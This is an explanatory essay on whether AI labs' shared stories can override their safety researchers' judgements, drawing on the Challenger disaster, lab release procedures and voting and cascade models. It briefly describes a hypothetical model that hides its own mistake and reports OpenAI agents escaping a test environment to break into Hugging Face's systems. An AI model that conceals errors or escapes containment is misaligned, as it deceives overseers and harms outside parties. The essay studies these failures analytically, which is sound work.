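# Can an AI lab's shared stories and norms override its researchers' safety judgements?

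## What does it mean for a shared story to override a safety judgement?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. They employ researchers to find out what a new model might do wrong, and they publish policies on how much testing and protection must come before release. Like most organisations, they also have a shared story about why they exist and what would happen if they stopped. One such story is that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, so careful people had better build it first. The question is whether a story like this can lead a lab to go ahead with something its own researchers think is unsafe.

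Suppose a tester spends two weeks with a new model and concludes that the lab should not release it yet. In a few long sessions, the model made a mistake and then hid it, and she expects worse once people give it real work. The lab's automated tests do not measure this behaviour, and every score is below the level at which the lab's policy requires more protection. An internal advisory group recommends release, the chief executive agrees, and the lab releases the model on the planned day.

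That outline doesn't show that a shared story influenced the release. The tester may have been wrong, or her colleagues may have read her notes and disagreed for good reasons. Senior staff may also never have seen the notes.

### Story, norm, rationale, judgement

A shared story, or narrative, is an account, common in an organisation, of what it is doing, why, and what would happen if it did otherwise. It may well be true. People repeat it because it makes sense of their work. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a study of 75 safety documents from three AI companies, builds on the view that repeated narratives help to settle what counts as knowledge. The documents are all public, so they are good evidence of what a company tells outsiders but weaker evidence of what its staff believe, since colleagues may tell each other a blunter version.

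A norm is a rule that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. "Don't bring a problem unless you can bring a fix" is a norm in many workplaces. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers have failed to learn from industrial disasters, lists hostility to problems without ready solutions among the warning signs. People can obey a norm without believing any story behind it, which is one reason to distinguish norms from stories.

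A rationale is a ready-made reason that an organisation reuses to justify a kind of decision, such as "if we stop, someone less careful will win". It is often a narrative shortened to one sentence. Reuse matters because people can give the same rationale for the next release whatever the tests have found, whereas an argument about one release depends on the facts of that release.

A safety judgement is a researcher's own view, based on evidence she has seen, of whether a model or practice is safe enough. It combines an estimate of how likely harm is with a view on how much risk is tolerable. The researcher may know more than anyone else at the lab about the likelihood of harm, but she has no special expertise in how much risk is tolerable. A chief executive can therefore accept her estimate in full and still disagree with her judgement.

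A shared story or norm overrides a safety judgement when it causes a decision to go against that judgement, or when it keeps anyone from voicing or even forming the judgement. Most of the difficulty lies in showing that the story or norm was the cause.

### Four ways a judgement can fail to count

The most visible form of override is rejection. The tester tells the decision-makers her concern, they understand it, and they go ahead anyway, much as NASA and its contractor did when they launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 against engineers' warnings. A warning can also be rejected without an open refusal. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department, which showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. By their account, the department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model, which removed the warning, so nobody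 had to overrule the analysts. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and the sale set off the run that destroyed it.

A judgement can also get lost as it passes up the organisation. The tester writes four pages, her manager passes on a paragraph, and the advisory group receives a table of scores with a remark about "some anomalies in long sessions". Nobody has lied, and the chief executive can sincerely say that no serious objection reached him. Kroll and colleagues treat this scattering of risk information as a hazard in its own right, citing the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where knowledge about the state of maintenance was fragmented.

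The tester may instead keep her view to herself. She may expect it to be poorly received, or assume that smarter people have already thought of it. According to Kroll and colleagues, employees are most likely to hide bad news when it might affect output or when they can offer no solution. Anyone who later reads the minutes will take her silence for agreement.

An override is hardest to detect when the safety judgement never forms, because there is no dissenter to interview. Suppose everyone at the lab believes that new models behave oddly in long sessions and that the next update will fix it. A tester who sees the model hide its mistake files an ordinary bug report and doesn't worry about it. Yet a missing judgement does not prove that a story suppressed it. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare algorithm whose developers used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were.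 Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still did not see it. The badly chosen measure can explain that failure without any shared story.

### The test for an override

So for each of the four, we also need to check whether the decision would have been different if the same people, with the same evidence and incentives, had not shared the story.

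Holding the people fixed rules out the explanation that one reckless executive was to blame. "The same evidence" has to include evidence that was within their reach but that they failed to notice; otherwise the test would miss every case in which a judgement never formed. The incentives cover pay, company shares, pressure from competitors and managers' power to dismiss people. If the tester kept quiet only because she feared for her job, that fear, rather than the story, explains her silence.

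Without the story, people could still consider that a rival might release something worse, but they would have to make the case on this occasion and say which rival, how soon and how much worse. Suppose the chief executive answers the tester that a competitor will launch a less protected model within a month. If he has looked into it and has good grounds, he would probably have decided the same way without a shared story, so there is no override. There is an override if nobody checked, the answer ended the discussion as it had ended earlier ones, and without it he would have given her three weeks to investigate.

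Nobody can rerun a decision without the shared story, so the evidence that the story overrode a safety judgement is always indirect. An investigator can ask whether outsiders reached the opposite conclusion from the same material, or whether the lab kept its conclusion when the facts used to justify it changed. If a lab's leaders justified haste last year because rivals were close behind, and justify it this year because rivals are ahead, then their rivals' position probably did not decide the matter. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because outsiders differ from insiders in more than the stories they believe, and haste can be right in both years.

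The test is known to miss some overrides. If money alone would have been enough to ship the model, the result is "no override", even if everyone involved sincerely acted on the story. Finding too few overrides seems better than finding too many, because the accusation is so easy to make after the event.

Staff may put speed ahead of safety because they believe in speed or because they are paid for it, and only the first would be a case of override. Ordinary speech does not distinguish the two. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his allegation of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". That description would fit a company whose staff are motivated by belief or by pay.

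### Why losing the argument is not enough

Reviewers will sometimes object to safe models. If fifty people each have an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a safe model is dangerous, the chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real reviewers talk to each other, so the figure is only an illustration, but a lab that gave every objector a veto would hold back many safe models. We can infer little from the fact that a dissenter was overruled until we know what she had seen and how the others answered her.

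The outcome doesn't settle who was right either. If the tester correctly estimates that the model has a one in twenty chance of causing serious harm, then nineteen times out of twenty it will cause none, and she will look foolish.

"Override" therefore describes how leaders reached a decision, whether or not the decision was good. They can override a mistaken safety judgement and the release can turn out fine. If they weigh a sound judgement honestly but still make the wrong decision, they haven't overridden it.

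### How a lab decides on a release

Labs have formal procedures for weighing safety judgements. The central document is a safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before training or release can continue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability in each.

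The chain begins with automated evaluations. Staff decide in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a level, and they compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can conclude that the model has or has not reached the level, or ask for deeper work, such as having experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. If the model has reached the level, the committee also assesses a second report, on the planned safeguards and the remaining risk, and recommends for or against release.

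The recommendation is not binding. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the committee's members and chair and can decide without the committee, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Individual judgement enters this chain from the start and at many points. Somebody chooses the evaluations and decides whether a strange result is a finding or a glitch. OpenAI says that the decision on whether a model has reached a level reflects not only scores but also "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, repeats the phrase and adds that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not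 rule this out. It also says that the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might fail.

This discretion helps the tester to a degree, because her long sessions count as part of the "totality of available evidence" even though no score reflects them. But it also lets the shared story influence the decision. Whoever weighs the evidence has to make assumptions about what is normal for a new model and what would be lost by delaying, and those are the assumptions a lab's shared stories are most able to supply.

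Anthropic's procedure leaves at least as much to judgement. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its reasoning on whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. No evaluation can answer that question. The case for going ahead sometimes rests partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy page that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

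These procedures are changing quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the advisory group "may" look at these determinations, which doesn't require it to do so. The tester's judgement could now be counted or disregarded at more points in the process.

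### Why a lab cannot install a culture

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating a better culture, one in which testers speak up and managers listen, as a remedy that can be given to a lab. They repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system that can be loaded onto an organisation to make it run more safely. On their account, culture consists of the norms, meanings and practices through which people work out the right thing to do. It affects which actions seem possible and legitimate but does not carry them out.

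One example comes from aviation, where some kinds of team training help a junior pilot to overrule a senior one when safety requires it. But the junior pilot's decision stands only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger catastrophe, which training cannot ensure. Appointing a devil's advocate has a similar limitation. Kroll and colleagues report that, in experiments, this has little effect when the others regard the dissent as a procedural exercise.

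Most of their cases come from outside frontier AI, and many come from inquiries into disasters, so the cases cannot show how often organisations with the same habits avoided disaster. The distinction between permission and influence does not depend on how often that happened, and it applies to the invented tester. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how the company implements it. Anthropic has a policy for reporting noncompliance that forbids retaliation, and this year it added a way to make informal inquiries. But the tester has no violation to report, because her lab followed its policy. Her complaint is that an unsafe model passed. She could change the outcome only if the lab had agreed, before anyone knew what she would find, that a finding like hers would delay the launch.

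## How did NASA come to fly Challenger against its engineers' advice?

The engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger were in much the same position as the tester. They thought the flight was unsafe, but NASA had no rule that made their worry a reason to stop. NASA launched on 28 January 1986, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven astronauts. A presidential commission then questioned the main participants under oath and printed their memos and charts. With that record, we can trace how far the engineers' judgement got and who never heard about it.

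### Five years of damaged seals

A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings.

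A test in 1977 showed that pressure bent the joint open slightly, although Thiokol had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He repeated the objection in two more memos, which his branch chief signed, and the Commission could find no reply to them. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the gap would cause serious trouble, and the design stayed the same.

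On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded an O-ring for the first time, to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned it at the headquarters review before the third flight. When two more rings came back eroded in February 1984, Thiokol argued for continuing to fly. It calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. That left a margin of about 5 per cent, and NASA flew the next mission "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

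In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Hot gas got past some of the first rings and blackened the grease behind them. Thiokol reported that cold had made this more likely, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". It sent managers at Marshall an 18-page analysis. Headquarters received one page, which left out temperature and gave the second ring's role as a backup as a reason for accepting the risk. But NASA had officially stopped counting the second ring as a backup in December 1982, because it might not seal once the joint had opened.

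On the April 1985 flight, the first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the second ring began to erode. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal launch constraint, which required managers to address the problem before each flight, but then waived it for six flights in a row. The conclusion that it was safe to fly did not change, even though the two facts behind it, the limit on erosion and the working backup, no longer held.

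Some engineers at Thiokol warned their managers about the seals. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on them, wrote to Bob Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, that the policy of flying "without fear of failure" was a mistake and that a similar leak between two booster segments could cost lives. Thiokol set up a task force, but it struggled to get help from the rest of the company, and one member, Robert Ebeling, began a report to management with the word "HELP!". In December another engineer, Brian Russell, wrote a memo asking to have the erosion problem marked as closed, although nobody had fixed it. He later told the Commission that he had written it because he was asked to.

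### The night before the launch

On 27 January, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon and put their case to Marshall by telephone in the evening. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is stiff, so the ring would be slow to fill the gap as the joint opened. In the company's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Lund presented the recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

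Marshall's managers attacked Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked soot too. They asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was appalled, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He said the new rule might make the shuttle wait until April. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, at first stood by his engineers, but then Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line.

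They took half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers and stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly tried again with photographs of the blackened grease. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend launching, and Kilminster read out the recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

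At about half past eleven Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to say that rough seas might delay the ships that recovered the boosters, but he did not mention the rings. He later told the Rogers Commission that the rings were an issue for his own level of management, which had resolved it, and that the launch broke no launch rule and needed no waiver. Aldrich, two other senior officials and the launch director testified that they had not known Thiokol had objected. Marshall's managers had kept the engineers' judgement from the people with the final say, after Thiokol's managers had rejected it. The rings were at about 31°F by launch time.

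### What 24 safe flights could show

Mulloy's point about 24 successful flights sounds reassuring, and we can work out how much reassurance it gives. Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴. To find the highest loss rate that the record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence, we set this equal to 0.05:

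p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

A record of 24 flights without a loss is compatible with a loss rate of almost 12 per cent. That is an upper limit, and the true rate could have been far lower. But with so few flights, it was difficult to distinguish a fairly safe shuttle from a dangerous one. A shuttle that failed once in 100 flights would have a 79 per cent chance of completing 24 safely, and one that failed once in 25 would still have a 38 per cent chance. NASA would have needed 299 safe flights to bring the upper limit below 1 per cent.

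Even this is too generous, because the calculation assumes that the next flight will resemble the earlier ones. Challenger's rings were 22°F colder than any that had flown before. Only four earlier flights had launched with rings at 63°F or below, and four safe flights are consistent with a loss rate of up to 53 per cent. Besides the flight count, Mulloy did cite tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although in a test rig rather than a real joint.

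The engineers had better evidence than they realised. The managers that night compared only the flights that had come back with damage, which were spread across temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This slightly exaggerates the effect because the dividing line was drawn after seeing the data, but Boisjoly had no such number when Marshall asked him to quantify his concern.

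Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done that analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported in the weeks after the accident that NASA officials had told the Commission they turned down the first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together". Given the charts they had seen, this criticism was reasonable, but it was a poor reason to launch because weak evidence of danger didn't show that launching was safe.

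### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) named this kind of history "the normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. People depart from a safety standard and nothing terrible happens, so they come to regard the departure as normal. They then judge the next departure against that new normal instead of the original standard. NASA's original standard was that no hot gas should reach the rings. This became a limit of 0.090 inches of erosion, and later a requirement that any damage should fall within past experience.

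Past success did much to make the erosion seem acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because each time the shuttle flew with eroded O-rings and nothing happened, people thought the next flight was less risky. With each return, they also came to see a wider range of damage as familiar. Aldrich testified that the booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so it never filed the reports that would have brought the problem to his office.

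That is also an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, which NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as a lack of communication within the layers of the agency's administration. Thiokol's 18 pages got shorter as they moved up the hierarchy, much as the tester's notes did. People who write summaries leave out whatever they consider settled, so nobody needed to hide anything.

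Production pressure gave people a reason to want the matter settled. The launch had already slipped several times, and a rule against flying below 53°F could have delayed it further. But PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a patient-safety website's summary of Vaughan's book, notes that she also pointed to knowledge scattered among separate groups and a culture in which people explained away unwelcome test results.

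On the night before the launch, the burden of proof also shifted. At a normal review, the contractor had to show that its boosters were ready. This time, Lund told the Rogers Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until days later, but Boisjoly felt it during the call. The shift decided the outcome because the engineers' whole argument was that nobody knew how the rings would behave at such temperatures. That would have been enough to stop the launch under the usual rule, but it could not prove that the boosters weren't ready, so the launch went ahead.

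### Good faith or pressure

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, summarises the Commission's wider verdict as being that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Thiokol had money at stake. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the contract to a competitor. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission that he had been at Marshall negotiating a further contract earlier in the week he travelled to the site.

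Vaughan disagrees with this account. She argues that managers and engineers followed the rules as they understood them and sincerely believed the launch was safe. In her view, they were wrong because they had learned over years of reviews to see damaged rings as an ordinary problem. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that she had checked managers' rule violations, which she came to call "alleged", against the documentary record. Mulloy's phone call to Aldrich fits her account well. He passed on the news about the ships because a launch guideline covered the weather at sea, but didn't mention the rings because no guideline covered their temperature.

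Boisjoly's testimony gives some support to each side. He thought that management "was under a lot of pressure to launch", and he said that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching, before or after the break. But he also said that managers were entitled to hear an engineer out and then decide. The main chart he presented that night came unchanged from an earlier briefing in Washington and included the grounds for continuing to fly, one of which he called "my comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. So the strongest opponent of this launch had accepted the earlier ones, at least provisionally, while warning that the problem needed urgent repair.

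Vaughan's reading better explains the years before the launch. People who knew they were gambling with lives would be unlikely to measure the damage, calculate a margin and sign their names to it flight after flight. Her reading also explains why the warning about cold could sound to Marshall like a repeat of an old argument. But the damage never became normal to everyone. Ray had objected since 1977, and by the end of 1985 Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, though he admitted he had told the wrong people.

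Pressure from NASA, Thiokol's customer, better explains what the company's managers decided during their half hour off the line. They had no new test results. Mason said that they had discussed an older test, in which a ring with a much deeper cut had still sealed, but that test did not address the cold. Since Lund's recommendation, however, NASA had made its displeasure plain. Mason denied that this had influenced him much, and Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider. Lund's explanation, that he had slipped into trying to prove the boosters would fail, is believable, but he may also have found it easier to admit to confusion than to giving in.

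The years 1981 to 1985 are therefore stronger evidence than the last night that a shared story can override a safety judgement. In those years, a common belief that the erosion was under control probably kept people from responding properly to warnings. On the last night, fear of offending the customer might have been enough to get the launch approved without that belief, and by the test in the previous section that would not be an override. The belief still mattered at Marshall, because without it Hardy would have had less reason to be appalled.

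### From NASA to AI labs

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the same thing may be happening at frontier labs. From Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, they identify four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They treat the reversed burden of proof as a result of production pressure. Oversight was eroded on the 737 MAX, for example, where Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

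They find a counterpart to each at the labs. Companies race one another, and the United States races China. When a model passes its tests and its release causes no visible disaster, people take this as proof that the model and the tests were good. Safety teams, product teams and executives have different incentives and see different information. The labs also write, apply and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them.

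The last of these is the easiest to confirm, since the labs' own frameworks describe such an arrangement. There is much less evidence for the claim about the burden of proof. Barkett and colleagues say that the burden has shifted at AI companies just as it did at NASA, but they cite general works on AI races and on cooperation between labs, not the record of any release. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when in doubt, which suggests the opposite. If the company does so consistently, doubt leads to caution, as it did at NASA's normal reviews.

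A larger difficulty is that all three cases, like those Kroll and colleagues collected, ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases do not show how often the mechanisms lead to failure. If, to use invented numbers, the four mechanisms were present in 90 per cent of organisations that suffer a disaster and 80 per cent of those that don't, finding them at a lab would raise the odds of disaster by only an eighth. If they were present in 10 per cent of the organisations that don't, finding them would multiply the odds by nine. Nobody has the real figures. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. They take this as a sign that the pattern is general, but the more common it is, the less we can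 learn from finding it at any one lab.

The comparison with NASA is also weaker where a problem can't be measured against an agreed standard. An engineer could measure 0.171 inches of erosion on an O-ring and compare that with a predicted maximum of 0.090. A tester who catches a model hiding a mistake has no agreed scale for how bad this is, and her lab often has no earlier standard to depart from. Barkett and colleagues see this as a reason for more concern, because in a young industry common practice can become the standard before anyone has shown that it is safe. They may be right, but the lack of an earlier standard also makes the theory harder to test, because it is difficult to show that a lab has drifted and isn't working out its rules for the first time.

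Evidence from inside the labs is scarce. The Commission had memos, charts and sworn testimony from both sides of the argument. Outsiders studying the labs rely mostly on published policies and on statements by former employees, who are more likely to have been unhappy than those who stayed. Barkett and colleagues also point to July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. We can't tell whether this was a case of normalised deviance without knowing what warnings staff had seen beforehand and how they had explained them.

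Barkett and colleagues concede most of this, writing that "consistency is not proof". We would expect safety researchers to leave and safety policies to loosen whether labs were drifting or learning under difficult conditions. They add that people in AI know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, though they doubt that knowing is enough. To tell drift from learning, they propose comparing the timing of changes in the labs' safety policies with outside events. A lab that is learning should change its policy when new safety findings appear, while one that is drifting should loosen it when competitors act. The results may be hard to interpret because a rival's new model adds competitive pressure and often also provides new evidence of what such models can do.

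## How can a group approve what its members think unsafe?

On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers' objections. But a group can also approve something that most of its members privately think unsafe without overruling anyone. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have described several ways this can happen, some of which don't require a shared story. When a story does matter, it may determine which questions the group asks, what people assume before they see any evidence, or what they stand to lose by disagreeing.

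### Voting on a checklist

A lab might release a model only if three conditions hold: its dangerous capabilities are below the policy's threshold, its safeguards resist attack, and staff can catch misuse quickly after release. Three reviewers might examine a model and each doubt a different condition.

| | Capabilities low enough? | Safeguards hold? | Misuse caught quickly? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
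| Reviewer A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reviewer C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the group votes on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one and the lab releases the model, even though all three members would vote against the release itself. None of them has reasoned badly, but majority votes on the reasons for a decision can commit a group to a conclusion most of its members reject. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

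List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give an example in which the dilemma favours safety. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. They consider whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Each point passes two to one, but each employee rejects one of them, so none would give up the money. Voting on the reasons therefore favours whichever action they are meant to justify, whether safe or risky. In the lab's case, that action is release.

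Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet three modest demands and always produce rational group judgements. In their sense, a person or group is rational if they take a position on every proposition, never contradict themselves and accept whatever follows from what they have accepted. The rule must accept any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are rational. It must give every member equal weight. And it must treat all propositions alike, so that the group's view of each depends only on how members judged that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

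The proof is short for three reviewers and two conditions. Suppose one reviewer accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each condition then has two supporters. The statement "the model meets both" has one supporter, and "the model does not meet both" has two. Under the three demands, the group's judgement on each statement can depend only on how many reviewers support it. If two are enough, the group accepts both conditions and also accepts that the model does not meet both, which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the group rejects "the model does not meet both", so it must accept that the model meets both. It must then accept each condition, which contradicts its rejection of each for having only two supporters.

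Every group therefore has to give something up. A lab that follows its checklist gives up treating all propositions alike, because it ignores what reviewers think about the release itself. A lab that lets its chief executive decide, as OpenAI does, gives up weighing its members' views equally. List and Pettit also consider requiring more than a simple majority. With four propositions at issue (the three conditions and the conclusion), requiring support from more than three quarters of the group is enough to prevent contradictions. For three reviewers, that means all of them must agree. No condition in the table has that much support, but the reviewers all agree that the model fails at least one, so the lab would hold it back without a group view on what was wrong with it. List and Pettit warn that most groups requiring this much agreement would get nothing done.

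The checklist, in which reviewers vote on each condition, may still be the better guide. If each reviewer judges each condition correctly four times in five, independently of the others, the checklist approves a model that meets all three conditions 72 per cent of the time, while a vote on release approves it only 52 per cent of the time. If the model fails one condition, the checklist wrongly approves it 8 per cent of the time, against 4.5 per cent for the vote on release. The lab must therefore choose between delaying more good models and releasing more bad ones. A reviewer who objects to the safeguards has some reason to drop her objection if she learns that two equally competent colleagues have checked them and found them sound.

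That defence is weaker when the reviewers are specialists. If A is the expert on capabilities, B on safeguards and C on misuse, then in each column the expert voted no and the other two outvoted her. Specialists are more likely than generalists to end up in this position because they tend to have doubts about different things. The result follows from logic, so it doesn't depend on whether people in an experiment behave like real colleagues, but it doesn't show that any AI lab has approved a model this way. The published procedures don't describe majority votes on conditions, although a chief executive who receives a table of passed tests is in much the same position as the group that votes by checklist.

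Someone has to write the list of dangers to check for, and a shared story can influence what they include. If everyone thinks of danger as weapons and cyberattacks, the tester who saw a model hide its mistake has nowhere on the list to record it. A story about rivals can also change what reviewers are asked to decide. If they have to agree that the danger is serious, that a delay would reduce it and that no competitor would take advantage, each of them has three possible grounds for voting against a delay. Those who want a delay then have to prove it is needed, when those who want to go ahead should have to prove it is safe. The burden of proof was reversed in the same way on the call before the Challenger launch.

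A group's earlier decisions can also constrain its later ones. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes have almost settled the matter. A lab might similarly agree in one meeting that models below a threshold can be released, and in another that a particular test measures the threshold. A reviewer who later distrusts a passing score is then asking the lab to reopen an earlier agreement, not just disputing the result for one model.

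### Following the people ahead

Reviewers who sign off one after another can reach the wrong decision even if they have only one question to answer. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people who decide in turn. Each has some private evidence and can see earlier people's choices but not their evidence. An informational cascade starts when the next person's best choice is to copy the others, whatever her own evidence shows.

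Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each reviewer has private evidence that is right two times in three. Wrongly approving the model is as bad as wrongly refusing it. The first reviewer follows her evidence. If the second reviewer's evidence supports her decision, he makes the same one. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. The third reviewer sees two approvals, but her own evidence suggests that the model is unsafe.

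She can work out how likely two approvals were in each case. If the model is safe, the first reviewer approves with probability 2/3. The second approves with probability 5/6, which is the 2/3 chance that his evidence is favourable plus half of the remaining 1/3. If the model is unsafe, these probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3.

Two approvals if safe: 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9

Two approvals if unsafe: 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9

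The approvals favour "safe" by 5 to 2, and her own evidence favours "unsafe" by 2 to 1. Together they give odds of 5 to 4, or about 56 per cent, that the model is safe, so she approves it. She would have approved it whatever her evidence was, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from her decision and faces the same choice, as does every later reviewer.

After two reviewers, the chance of a correct cascade is 5/9 and the chance of a wrong one is 2/9. Otherwise the two have disagreed and the process starts again. The share of cascades that end up wrong is therefore 2/(5 + 2), or about 29 per cent. A reviewer working alone would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so watching everyone else's decisions barely helps. If the reviewers had shared their evidence and gone with the majority of it, a group of 25 would have been wrong about 4 per cent of the time, and a group of 101 less than once in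 a thousand.

The third reviewer's case for approving is narrow, and it assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If she thinks releasing an unsafe model is more than 1.25 times as bad as delaying a safe one, odds of 5 to 4 that the model is safe aren't good enough, and she should refuse. A lab's story about how harmful delay would be can therefore affect whether she follows the others.

A story can also set the starting assumption. If everyone at the lab believes, before any testing, that a new model is 70 per cent likely to be safe, one reviewer's bad result lowers that to only 54 per cent. Even the first reviewer therefore approves the model against her own evidence, and so does everyone after her. This is a cascade, although nobody influenced anyone else during the review, and more tests of the same quality wouldn't change the lab's decision unless people shared their results. The story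 overrides their judgement if the 70 per cent comes from repetition and nobody has checked it, but not if it comes from a sound record with earlier models.

The order in which people speak matters too. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone copies her and the group's decision reflects only her evidence. In the example, the group would then be wrong almost 33 per cent of the time instead of 29, so later reviewers would be better off if she were slightly less reliable than they are. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that some courts guard against this. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, and US Navy courts have a similar practice.

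Cascades are easy to break because they rest on the evidence of so few people. In the 1992 model, a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private evidence is enough to make the next person use her own evidence again, even if thousands have already followed the crowd. A cascade is therefore a poor explanation of what happened at NASA between 1981 and 1985. People there kept believing that the O-rings were under control after a flight with nearly twice the calculated maximum erosion, which was much stronger evidence than one engineer's opinion. They must have had other reasons for believing this.

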